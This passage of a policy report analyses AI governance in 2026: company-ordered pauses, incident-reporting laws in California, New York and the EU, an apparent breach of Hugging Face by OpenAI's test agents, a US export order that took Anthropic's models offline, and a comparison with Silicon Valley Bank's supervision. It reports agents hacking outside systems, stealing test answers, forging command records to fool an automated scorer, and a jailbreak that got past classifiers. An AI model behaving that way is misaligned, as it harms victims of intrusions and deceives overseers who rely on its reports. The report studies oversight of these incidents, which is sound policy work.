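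Competition can also reward restraint. Amodei describes a "Race to the Top", in which recruits and customers prefer a responsible company and its rivals then copy it. He reports that competitors became interested in Anthropic's practices after job candidates cited those practices in turning them down. He considers a general halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful systems first. But he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

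OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters in August that it was important to start building tools for coordinating the pace of AI development across companies and countries. In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called for developers to act collectively and for governments to change developers' incentives.

### A choice or a check?

Two companies announced or confirmed five stops in fifteen weeks, which is good evidence that executives can stop work despite commercial pressure. The shelving of GPT-6.1 is the most persuasive case, because OpenAI had planned to launch it the following month and gave up the launch over test results.

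But as far as is publicly known, executives chose every one of these stops. Showing that anyone else inside a company can stop a model would require a case in which someone did so against the executives' wishes, and no such case at OpenAI or Anthropic in 2026 is public. OpenAI's executives had the same authority before the breach as they did in August, but according to The New York Times, they put speed first when employees warned them.

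A formal power can affect decisions even when nobody uses it. An executive who knows that the Safety and Security Committee can halt a release has a reason to shelve a doubtful model before the committee asks. This may have happened with GPT-6.1, but the committee's deliberations are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell. The committee's power is less likely to explain the training pauses, since its explicit power is over releases.

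Leaving the decision to executives also has an advantage, because a chief executive can order a stop within minutes, while a board has to meet and learn the facts first. Requiring a board vote for every stop would therefore make delays worse. It would be better to let any of several people order a stop but require wider agreement to resume. None of the three frameworks contains such a rule.

A company can also depend less on its executives by agreeing beforehand on what would trigger a pause. Forethought proposed that a developer commit to pausing, at least temporarily, if it makes three years' worth of software progress in 18 months. During the pause, the developer would investigate whether AI had caused the acceleration. It could then continue only with strong protective measures, including having a responsible outside organisation sign off on high-stakes decisions.

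Forethought's proposal would stop work when progress doubled, unless the protections were already in place. Anthropic's policy has a similar threshold, but it calls for more security research, comprehensive logs of AI development, systematic alignment assessments and a Risk Report with outside review. Training can continue in the meantime, and two officers would have to decide to stop it.

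## Deadlines for telling governments about AI incidents

Company executives ordered every known stop at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026. A government that wanted to order one would first have to learn that something had gone wrong, usually from the company itself. Recent incident reporting laws require the company to tell an authority by a deadline. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that only China and the EU had adopted such a requirement for general-purpose AI by July 2025. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and laws in New York and Illinois follow at the start of 2027.

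### What the laws require

Under SB 53, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), developers of frontier models must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
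- a model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading control.

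New York's RAISE Act originally defined an incident more broadly, including a critical failure of "technical or administrative controls", according to the National Law Review. Penalties ran up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, adopts California's definition and cuts the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. Illinois uses the same definition and, like New York, sets a 72-hour deadline.

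Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" (act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The table summarizes the definition of a serious incident that DLA Piper (2025) quotes. The EU's code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, specifies how many days providers have to report each kind of harm.

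| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act as amended | EU: AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reportable incident | The four kinds above | The same four | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of duties that protect fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Under the code, 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
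| Start of the clock | Discovery of the incident | A determination that an incident has occurred, or facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that it has | Under the code, awareness that the company's model was involved |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services; for 24-hour reports, a suitable authority such as the police | A new office in the Department of Financial Services; for 24-hour reports, a suitable authority | The European Commission's AI Office, and national authorities as appropriate |
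| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025, with fines from 2 August 2026 |

Article 73 of the AI Act sets separate deadlines for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The European Commission (2025) noted in draft guidance that these deadlines do not apply to reports about general-purpose models.

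California and New York also require large developers (annual revenue above $500 million) to submit a summary every three months of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. A company in California can choose another reasonable schedule, but in New York the office must agree to it. These summaries are the only regular way for either state to learn about models that a company uses but has not released. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), by two researchers at the Institute for Law & AI, warns of a weakness in duties of this kind. If a company must report only what its risk assessments find, and no law sets a minimum standard for those assessments, it has a reason to do fewer or less rigorous ones.

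### Why the state laws did not cover the Hugging Face breach

Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the fourth kind of incident, deception of the developer, could apply. Arnold and Llerena examined the elements of that definition in the week after OpenAI admitted responsibility. The agents had arguably deceived OpenAI by trying to pass its test with stolen answers, but they may simply have used every means they had. The exception for tests probably did not apply, because the test was meant to elicit hacking, not deception. The hardest element to satisfy was the increase in catastrophic risk, since a break-in with limited financial harm and no injuries is much less severe than the mass casualties described in the statute.

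It is unclear whether the false command records that METR found in August count as deception, because the agents meant them for an automated scorer.

Like Arnold and Llerena, California's officials concluded that the breach did not meet the state's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The laws in New York and Illinois were not yet in force, and their definition would probably have led to the same conclusion.

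This result is strange because California's list of catastrophic conduct includes both an unsupervised cyberattack and an escape from the developer's control, and both had just happened. But the law mostly requires a report only after people have been hurt or the damage is enormous, when the government would hear about it anyway. Arnold and Llerena identify a different flaw in the exception for deception. Officials often need a report to judge whether a model was deceptive or has become more dangerous, but the company has to report only if both are already true.

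State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, also wrote SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Wiener told Pho that Newsom should have accepted the earlier bill. It would have required developers to report incidents within 72 hours, undergo yearly outside audits and be able to shut their models down completely, according to the law firm ZwillGen.

### Whether European law covered it

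OpenAI reported the breach to the AI Office, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, conclude that the breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, think the definition of a serious incident arguably does not cover the breach.

The model behind most of the attack was never for sale, which is part of the difficulty. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, as Huxiu's legal commentary *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) notes. OpenAI could therefore argue that it had no duty to report what its research model did. But the other model in the attack, GPT-5.6 Sol, had gone on general release on 9 July, two days before the breach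 began. That is a good argument for a duty to report, but it depends on chance. If OpenAI had run the test on the research model alone, the argument would not apply, even though the break-in could have been just as bad.

The other difficulty is whether the harm was serious enough. The breach didn't kill anyone, shut down critical infrastructure or do any obvious serious damage to property. The Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but Fischer and Presta note that this guidance isn't binding. The case for reporting is strong for a company that has signed the code of practice, which has a five-day deadline for exactly this kind of event, but much weaker for one that hasn't.

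OpenAI filed a report after its agents took over a German wiki, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. But it sent no formal report about another incident, known as RubyGems after a library of free software, a Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The AI Office knew about that incident and was in contact with the company.

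### When each clock would have started

OpenAI learned on 20 July that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. If all of these laws had been in force and had covered the breach, New York's 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 23 July, the EU code's five-day deadline on 25 July and California's 15-day deadline on 4 August. OpenAI told the public about the breach on 21 July, so none of these deadlines would have made it disclose sooner.

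By then, 55 days had passed since staff at OpenAI noticed the first warning sign. A deadline that runs from discovery does not prevent that kind of delay. It can even reward a company for slow detection, because the deadline does not start running until the company discovers the incident.

The result changes if near misses (safeguard failures that have not yet harmed anyone outside) count. The table also shows when reports would have been due on the two earlier discoveries. The breach lasted from 11 to 13 July.

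| What OpenAI's staff found | Due after 72 hours | Due after 5 days | Due after 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June: agents exchanging messages and getting into the network through a server | 30 June | 2 July | 12 July |
| 5 July: evidence that someone had taken control of that server | 8 July | 10 July | 20 July |
| 20 July: the agents' attack on Hugging Face | 23 July | 25 July | 4 August |

With either of the shorter deadlines, a government would have heard about both near misses before the breach began, but with California's 15 days it would have heard about neither in time. A reporting law therefore gives little early warning unless it covers near misses as well as severe harm and requires companies to report near misses in less than two weeks.

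Even a strict law would have depended on people at OpenAI recognising that they had something to report, and the staff who investigated on 27 June thought the run could continue. New York's law reduces this problem a little, because the reporting period can start once a company has learned enough to believe that an incident has occurred, even if it has not formally decided that one has. But the statute does not specify whose knowledge counts as the company's, and at OpenAI the responders knew more than their leaders.

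Deadlines are more useful when a company knows about an incident and keeps it to itself. Fischer and Presta describe two such cases. OpenAI waited a month before emailing a general public inbox to tell the Australian government that an agent had broken into a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It later apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation. Google took nearly two months to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when The Wall Street Journal asked for a comment. A 72-hour rule that covered such break-ins would have forbidden OpenAI's month-long wait. It would not have helped with the German wiki, which outside researchers discovered before OpenAI or the AI Office did.

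### OpenAI's proposal and its voluntary targets

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring companies to monitor new models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems. It also asked the state to require stronger cybersecurity throughout development. Monitoring would directly address slow discovery of incidents, which a shorter reporting deadline would not.

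OpenAI also had commercial reasons to make it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) notes in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* that the company had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier. By August, OpenAI was already paying for such monitoring. Darren Kimura, a technology executive, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that competitors may not have the resources to absorb the same costs. That is a reason to limit the requirement to companies with very capable models, but hardly a reason to reject it, since a small company's agents can also break into a hospital's network.

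OpenAI has also set voluntary targets of six and twelve business days for disclosing incidents, or 8 to 10 and 16 to 18 calendar days. Both are much longer than New York's deadline, and the second is longer than California's. A voluntary target can apply to incidents that no statute covers, but no authority can fine a company for missing it.

California has not changed the law so far. At the end of November, Fischer and Presta described the same deadlines and narrow definition. SB 53 provides for a yearly review, starting by 1 January 2027, in which the state's Department of Technology recommends updates to the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The review does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident, which excluded the breach.

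### How low the threshold should be

The research organisation GovAI recommends in *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* that developers report near misses, as well as incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. GovAI argues that the public learned of the recent break-ins only through independent researchers and disclosures by AI companies, victims and government evaluators. Arnold and Llerena would make companies report whatever is most likely to change a government's understanding of the risks, including unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced ability in hacking or biology, and security failures. Both proposals would give officials information while there is still time to prevent harm.

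The main objection is that agencies would receive more reports than they could handle. METR has found that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks, and OpenAI has run tens of thousands of agents in a single series of tests. If every attempt to get around a restriction counted as a near miss, one company could generate thousands of reports a week. Under Europe's data protection law, which combines a 72-hour deadline with a low reporting threshold, regulators received more than 160,000 data breach notifications in the first 20 months.

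A low threshold also encourages defensive reporting, in which lawyers report everything that might count and write as little as possible about each case. SB 53 would make that easy, because its reporting form has to cover only the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a short plain statement, and whether it involved internal use. An official with a hundred such forms could not tell which one described agents taking over a server. Companies that monitor their models closely would also have more to report than careless ones, and might attract more scrutiny as a result.

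These are good arguments against requiring a full report on every near miss, but not against requiring a brief notice. Arnold and Llerena suggest a simple notice while the company is still containing an incident, then a thorough account once it is over or if officials ask for one. They would let companies combine and anonymise some reports so that they do not suffer for uncovering their own problems. GovAI proposes trying out safe harbours, which would protect companies that report early and candidly from some legal consequences.

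Rules for reporting computer failures in other industries already work in stages. Under the EU's cybersecurity directive, NIS2, operators of essential services must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours and normally a final report within a month after that. Under the EU's faster rules for financial firms, a bank must notify its supervisor within four hours of classifying a computer failure as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. American banks have 36 hours after determining that a serious computer incident has occurred, and American nuclear reactor operators have as little as one hour to report the most serious events.

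These deadlines also start only when an organization becomes aware of an incident or makes a later decision, so they do not solve the problem of slow discovery either. But their reporting thresholds are much lower. NIS2 covers incidents capable of causing severe disruption, and an American bank has to report a failure that is reasonably likely to disrupt its services, even if no customer has lost money. An AI law on this model would have covered the takeover of OpenAI's server, because it was plainly capable of leading to a serious attack.

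### What the recipients can do

California's Office of Emergency Services mainly coordinates the response to disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes. Under SB 53 it must review incident reports, and it may pass them to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies or the federal government. The statute gives the office no power to inspect a company, demand further documents or halt a training run. If a large developer fails to report, the state's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million, which is less than the lowest estimate of what OpenAI spent on computing power to investigate the breach.

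California has also yet to decide how the office will sort the incident information it receives, according to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026). One of that report's writers has since joined the office. From 2027 the office must publish a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed, without naming companies. The first summary may leave out the Hugging Face breach, because the state does not consider it a critical safety incident.

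New York's office will be in a better position. The companies it oversees will pay its costs, so its staffing will depend less on the state budget, and it belongs to a department that already receives banks' reports of cyber incidents. It can write rules, including ones that require companies to report further information that would help safety. It could arguably use that power to require reports of near misses without a new statute. But it has no express power to stop a test or a training run.

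The EU's AI Office has the strongest powers of the three. It had more than 125 staff in 2025, and since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and enforce its demands with fines. On 29 August the Commission confirmed that it had sent its first requests for information to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and more than 30 other providers, according to Huxiu. The AI Office also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' break-ins because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report.

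The confirmation came 39 days after OpenAI publicly admitted responsibility. At the end of November, Uuk (2026), *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, still led with the Commission's questions to the two companies. This pace is reasonable for establishing whether a company broke the law, but far too slow to interrupt an attack that lasts three days. The Commission can also restrict a model's sale or order it withdrawn from the European market, but that would not stop a company in San Francisco from testing a model it has never sold.

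A report on 8 July about the compromised server would therefore have reached officials three days before the breach, but none of them would have had clear power to stop the tests. They could have called OpenAI and asked hard questions, which might have led an executive to reconsider the decision to restart. They could also have alerted the federal government, which Arnold and Llerena expect to take the lead when national security is at stake.

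That route has gaps too. SB 53 expressly allows California to forward incident reports and employees' disclosures, but its list omits the quarterly summaries of risks from internal use, where signs of automated AI research would most likely appear. New York's law allows its office to share both incident reports and summaries. No federal law clearly requires a company to report such a break-in directly to the federal government.

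## The US order that took two Anthropic models offline in June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Two days later, the chief executive of Amazon told federal officials about a weakness in the model, though no law required anyone to report it. The next day, the Commerce Department forbade Anthropic to give any foreign national access to Fable 5 or its sister model, Mythos 5, without a licence. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone that evening. The department withdrew the order after 18 days.

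### From release to shutdown

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5, which has fewer, went to a small group of organisations that use it to defend computer systems. Fable 5 went to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests resembling a cyberattack. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company spent the weeks before launch trying to break Fable 5's safeguards together with US officials, the UK's AISI and private groups, and nobody found a universal jailbreak.

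Some officials wanted export controls before anyone had reported a weakness. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) relays a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out. Officials had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to an earlier Mythos model, and Anthropic then told them it had added about 50 more. Officials suspected that one of the additions, a South Korean telecommunications firm, had ties to China. Anthropic was also in a legal fight with the Pentagon, which had labelled it a supply-chain risk after it refused to let its models control autonomous weapons or carry out mass surveillance of Americans.

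Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit one. Amazon told Anthropic. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They sent him to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he told Bessent about it the same day. Jassy added that he was also worried about the hacking abilities of other companies' models.

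Accounts of 12 June differ. In Politico's *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic*, administration officials said they had trouble reaching Amodei because he was at a wellness retreat. Anthropic called this "absolutely false", and a person close to the company said he was on the phone within 75 minutes of the officials' first request. According to eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington*, the White House demanded at about 1 pm Eastern time that Anthropic disable the models within roughly 90 minutes. Amodei argued that the jailbreak was narrow, and the deadline passed. A letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 pm, and both models were offline by 10 pm.

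The 90-minute deadline therefore came from a telephone demand, which Anthropic did not meet. It did comply with the letter, in which Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties.

### How an "is informed" letter works

The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, keeps a list of goods and technologies that companies may not send to certain countries without a licence. Adding something to the list normally takes a published rule. With an "is informed" letter, the bureau can instead require one company to get a licence for a particular kind of transaction, starting when the company receives the letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department keeps these letters private and has often used them to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China.

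Lutnick cited two legal grounds. The first is a section of the export regulations about military intelligence. The text published by the Bureau of Industry and Security allows the bureau to tell a company "individually by specific notice" that the company needs a licence because of an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military-intelligence services of China, Russia or several other countries. The second is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

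Neither ground required Lutnick to hold a hearing first. The 2018 Act exempts most of what the department does under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, which makes agencies consult the public and lets courts review their reasoning. A company can still ask a court to rule that the department exceeded its powers, but that takes time. Reuters reported that Lutnick cited the danger of foreign military intelligence using the models, but according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), he did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

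Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told a House committee in July that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one (S&P Global, 2026). Applications for export licences, however, are also reviewed by the State, Defense and Energy departments. Under export law, one department can therefore forbid an activity alone, but three more review a company's request to resume it.

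Fable 5 is a hosted service, so users send text to servers that Anthropic controls or rents and get text back. The order covered it because the department treated access to the model as a "release" of it. Under the deemed-export rule, releasing a controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. A foreigner here is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident, even if they work for Anthropic.

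Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it had to cut off Americans as well. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that when Amodei called Lutnick that night and told him the models would have to go offline, Lutnick replied that this was the goal. Anthropic later changed its privacy policy to allow it to collect nationality data, as HSF Kramer noted, so it might be able to obey another such order without cutting off its American customers.

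### Doubts about its legality

The main doubt is whether using a hosted model counts as exporting it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that it probably does not, because a user never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code. The bureau wrote in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), it also issued three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that did not treat remote use of software as an export, and the cloud industry still relies on them. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would be unnecessary if the department already had that power.

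The department's best reply is that a rival could distill a model by sending it huge numbers of questions and training its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused foreign laboratories of doing this. But under the regulations, giving a finished program to a foreigner in the United States is not a deemed export, even though an expert can, with effort, reconstruct some of its source code. It is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should carry more weight than the possibility of reconstructing code.

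Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, suggests a different theory, in which the controlled technology is the model's output, such as instructions for a cyberattack. He considers the legal framework plausible on its face. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models themselves and did not mention particular outputs. The letter became public four days after he sent it.

The order was also much broader than the rule behind it. The rule concerned military intelligence in a few countries, but the order's ban extended to Canadian engineers and British banks. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2021) restricted what Americans may do in support of such military-intelligence users. That restriction might suit a hosted service better, since providing access is arguably a form of support, but it would cover only those users.

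The provision on interim controls requires interagency review and public notice. Four members of the House, two from each party, asked in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) whether the department had met those requirements.

Anthropic cooperated and did not sue. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reported that a customer did, claiming "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm to its business. The department withdrew the order a week later, which may leave the court with little to decide. The legal doubts are serious, but they did not delay the shutdown, because a company that ignores such a letter risks prosecution long before a judge can rule on it.

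### Hours to stop, weeks to review

| Interval | Length |
|---|---|
| Release of Fable 5 (9 June) to Jassy's warning to Bessent (11 June) | 2 days |
| Jassy's warning to Lutnick's letter (12 June) | About a day |
| Lutnick's letter to both models being offline | Less than 5 hours |
| Lutnick's letter to the partial return of Mythos 5 (26 June) | 14 days |
| Lutnick's letter to the withdrawal of the controls (30 June) | 18 days |

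Decision latency was under four days even when counted from the model's release, compared with at least 54 days in the Hugging Face case. The government's speed was partly luck, since the warning reached it only because Jassy was already on the phone.

The review was slower partly because the government had no standing procedure, meaning a response that officials write and approve beforehand for a stated trigger. Anthropic's engineers were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but by Tuesday the talks had reached an impasse. According to press accounts, officials were asking for safeguards that nobody could bypass, which security experts consider impossible for any current model. On 18 June the House members asked what criteria the department would use to restore access and who would decide. Officials would have settled both points in a standing procedure before the order went out.

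At least six government bodies took part in the technical discussions. A US official told Axios that CAISI and the NSA had rejected Anthropic's first changes, and that agency heads approved the later ones gradually. Anthropic spent some of the 18 days training a new classifier to block the technique Amazon had found.

On 26 June, Lutnick allowed a list of organisations to use Mythos 5 again, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. The list covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Fortune (2026). Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick kept the right to change it "at any time". The restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place, so the model with weaker safeguards came back first. That makes sense if the department was worried about who could use the model, since it could vet a hundred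 organisations but not the public.

Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and access to Fable 5 resumed the next day. In return, Anthropic promised to look for and fix security risks, to work with the government on standards for releasing models, and to report malicious activity. The department reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its promises. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, points out that Lutnick set no criteria for reimposing it and offered no notice, hearing or appeal.

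### Was the danger real?

The public evidence suggests that this jailbreak was minor. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities. It also reports that every model tested could write the same exploit code, including Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

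The new classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but it also interrupts legitimate programming work more often. Anthropic writes that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. This is hard to reconcile with the official's account that CAISI had found the first changes inadequate.

The government has not published its own tests, so it may know something outsiders do not. David Sacks, an adviser to the president, said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable. Kessler testified that the order rested on the government's evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". The press also reported that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Hoefer (2026) notes in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that this report had a single source and that, according to Anthropic, officials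 never raised the matter with the company.

### Stopping first and examining later

Hoefer gives the best argument for what the department did. Once a dangerous capability has spread, no government can recall it, so waiting for proof that a model adds something new may mean acting too late. A mistaken release could lead to attacks that nobody can undo, which is worse than customers losing some weeks of use to a mistaken shutdown. Officials can also establish that a model has a sensitive ability much faster than they can establish that no other available model has it.

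The argument is weaker for a hosted model such as Fable 5. Anthropic could have switched it off at any time, so spending a day checking Amazon's report would have added one day of risk. Anthropic had compared the reported results with other models by the evening of the letter. A shutdown also harms defenders, who were using Mythos 5 to find flaws before criminals did. Officials can reasonably stop a model for a day or two on a credible warning, but they should have to show that rival models cannot do the same thing to keep it offline for 18 days.

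Critics argue that such a power invites error and favouritism. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, objects that the department published no criteria, acted on a third party's claim and left later governments a tool they can use against any company they dislike. The suspicion of favouritism is reasonable because the department took no action against OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which could do what Fable 5 had done, and the defence secretary publicly celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon was right to break with Anthropic.

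None of this proves a political motive. The administration also held back OpenAI's GPT-5.6, though by request and without a threat of prosecution. Without published standards or evidence, nobody outside the government can tell whether a decision was cautious or vindictive. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary process in Executive Order 14409.

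Even critics mostly accept that the government needs some power of this kind. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases under a fair and transparent statute. The Center for American Progress would let the executive restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure and court review.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill from July, shows that an appeal need not delay a shutdown. The secretary of homeland security could order a company to shut down a model after a serious incident, such as a loss of control. The company would have to obey at once, but could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours. The secretary would have five days to reply, and silence would count as refusal. The company could also go to a federal appeals court, and the secretary would have to report to Congress. Under these rules, Anthropic would have had a first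 answer within a week. However, the bill requires an incident outside structured testing, so a jailbreak that testers found would not justify an order.

### Training runs and internal use

An export order can apply to some internal deployment. The June order covered Anthropic's foreign employees, and giving a researcher direct access to a model's weights fits the idea of a "release" much better than giving a customer access to the model does. Such an order could therefore keep many researchers from working with a model that the company has never sold. Rozenshtein warns that these researchers might include the people needed to fix the fault that worried the government.

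The order could not forbid a training run itself. American citizens and permanent residents could continue the run on computers in the United States, because nothing would cross a border or reach a foreigner. AI agents have no nationality, so the more of the research they do, the less an export order would slow it. The order might make matters worse by removing some of the people who supervise the agents.

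Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024), in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, surveyed the alternatives and concluded that robust oversight would almost certainly need new legislation. They listed the Defense Production Act among the most promising existing powers. This Korean War law lets the president direct private industry for national defence. President Biden used it in 2023 to make companies report on their training runs, an order that President Trump later rescinded. The government can use the Act to learn that a run is under way, but Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, doubt that it could even compel a company to submit a model for vetting, which is less drastic than stopping a run. The Act also needs periodic renewal, and the extension in force in June ran only through September 2026, according to Lawfare.

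The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the basis of most American sanctions, lets the president block transactions in which foreigners have an interest. It exempts "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. A company training a model in the United States for its own use may also have no foreign transaction to block. Lieu's bill would not fill this gap, since it applies only to companies that make the model available to others. For a training run or a model used only by American staff, the government would probably have to rely on persuasion, backed by the threat of restricting the company's other models.

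## The failure of Silicon Valley Bank and the emergency powers of financial regulators

In June 2026 the Commerce Department could take two Anthropic models offline within hours, but it had no agreed way to decide when they could return. American financial regulators prepare for emergencies more thoroughly. In March 2023 they closed Silicon Valley Bank, guaranteed its customers' deposits and opened an emergency lending programme within four days of learning about the run on the bank. But supervisors had found serious weaknesses at the bank 16 months earlier and had not made it fix them.

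The Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, supervised Silicon Valley Bank alongside a California state regulator. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures each depositor for up to $250,000 and takes over banks that fail.

### Sixteen months of findings

Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology start-ups and their investors, tripled in size between 2019 and 2021. It put most of the new deposits into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. About 88% of its deposits were uninsured when it failed, according to *Federal Deposit Insurance Act* (2025), a report by GAO, the audit office of Congress. Customers with uninsured deposits had good reason to withdraw them as soon as they doubted the bank.

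In April 2023 the Federal Reserve published a review of its supervision of Silicon Valley Bank. According to the Fed's *Executive Summary*, the bank moved into a more strictly supervised group in February 2021, when its assets passed $100 billion, and a new team took over. The table shows that team's work, starting with its first findings on liquidity, a bank's ability to pay out cash on demand.

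| Date | Step | Days since the first findings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 November 2021 | Six findings on liquidity | 0 |
| 31 May 2022 | Three findings on the board, risk management and internal audit | 210 |
| 17 August 2022 | First downgrade of the bank since at least 2017 | 288 |
| 15 November 2022 | Finding that the bank's interest-rate models are unreliable | 378 |
| 14 February 2023 | Staff name the bank to the Fed's governors as an example of a large firm with significant risks | 469 |
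| 10 March 2023 | The bank fails with 31 findings open | 493 |

The new team considered a downgrade as early as autumn 2021. According to the Federal Reserve's chapter on supervision, Fed staff decided they did not yet have the evidence, because the previous team had rated the bank satisfactory only a few months before. The old rating thus became the default, and the bank counted as sound until somebody proved otherwise, although it had grown enormously since examiners gathered the evidence for that rating.

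After the August downgrade, supervisors began drafting a memorandum of understanding, an informal enforcement action to address the bank's failings. The San Francisco Fed, two groups of staff in Washington and the California regulator were all involved in drafting it. They also considered waiting for further examinations that might add to it. When the bank failed, they had been working on the memorandum for more than seven months and had not delivered it. The Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics* records that in January 2023 a Fed group discussed another downgrade, for interest-rate risk, and had no concerns about downgrading the bank again; that downgrade also came too late.

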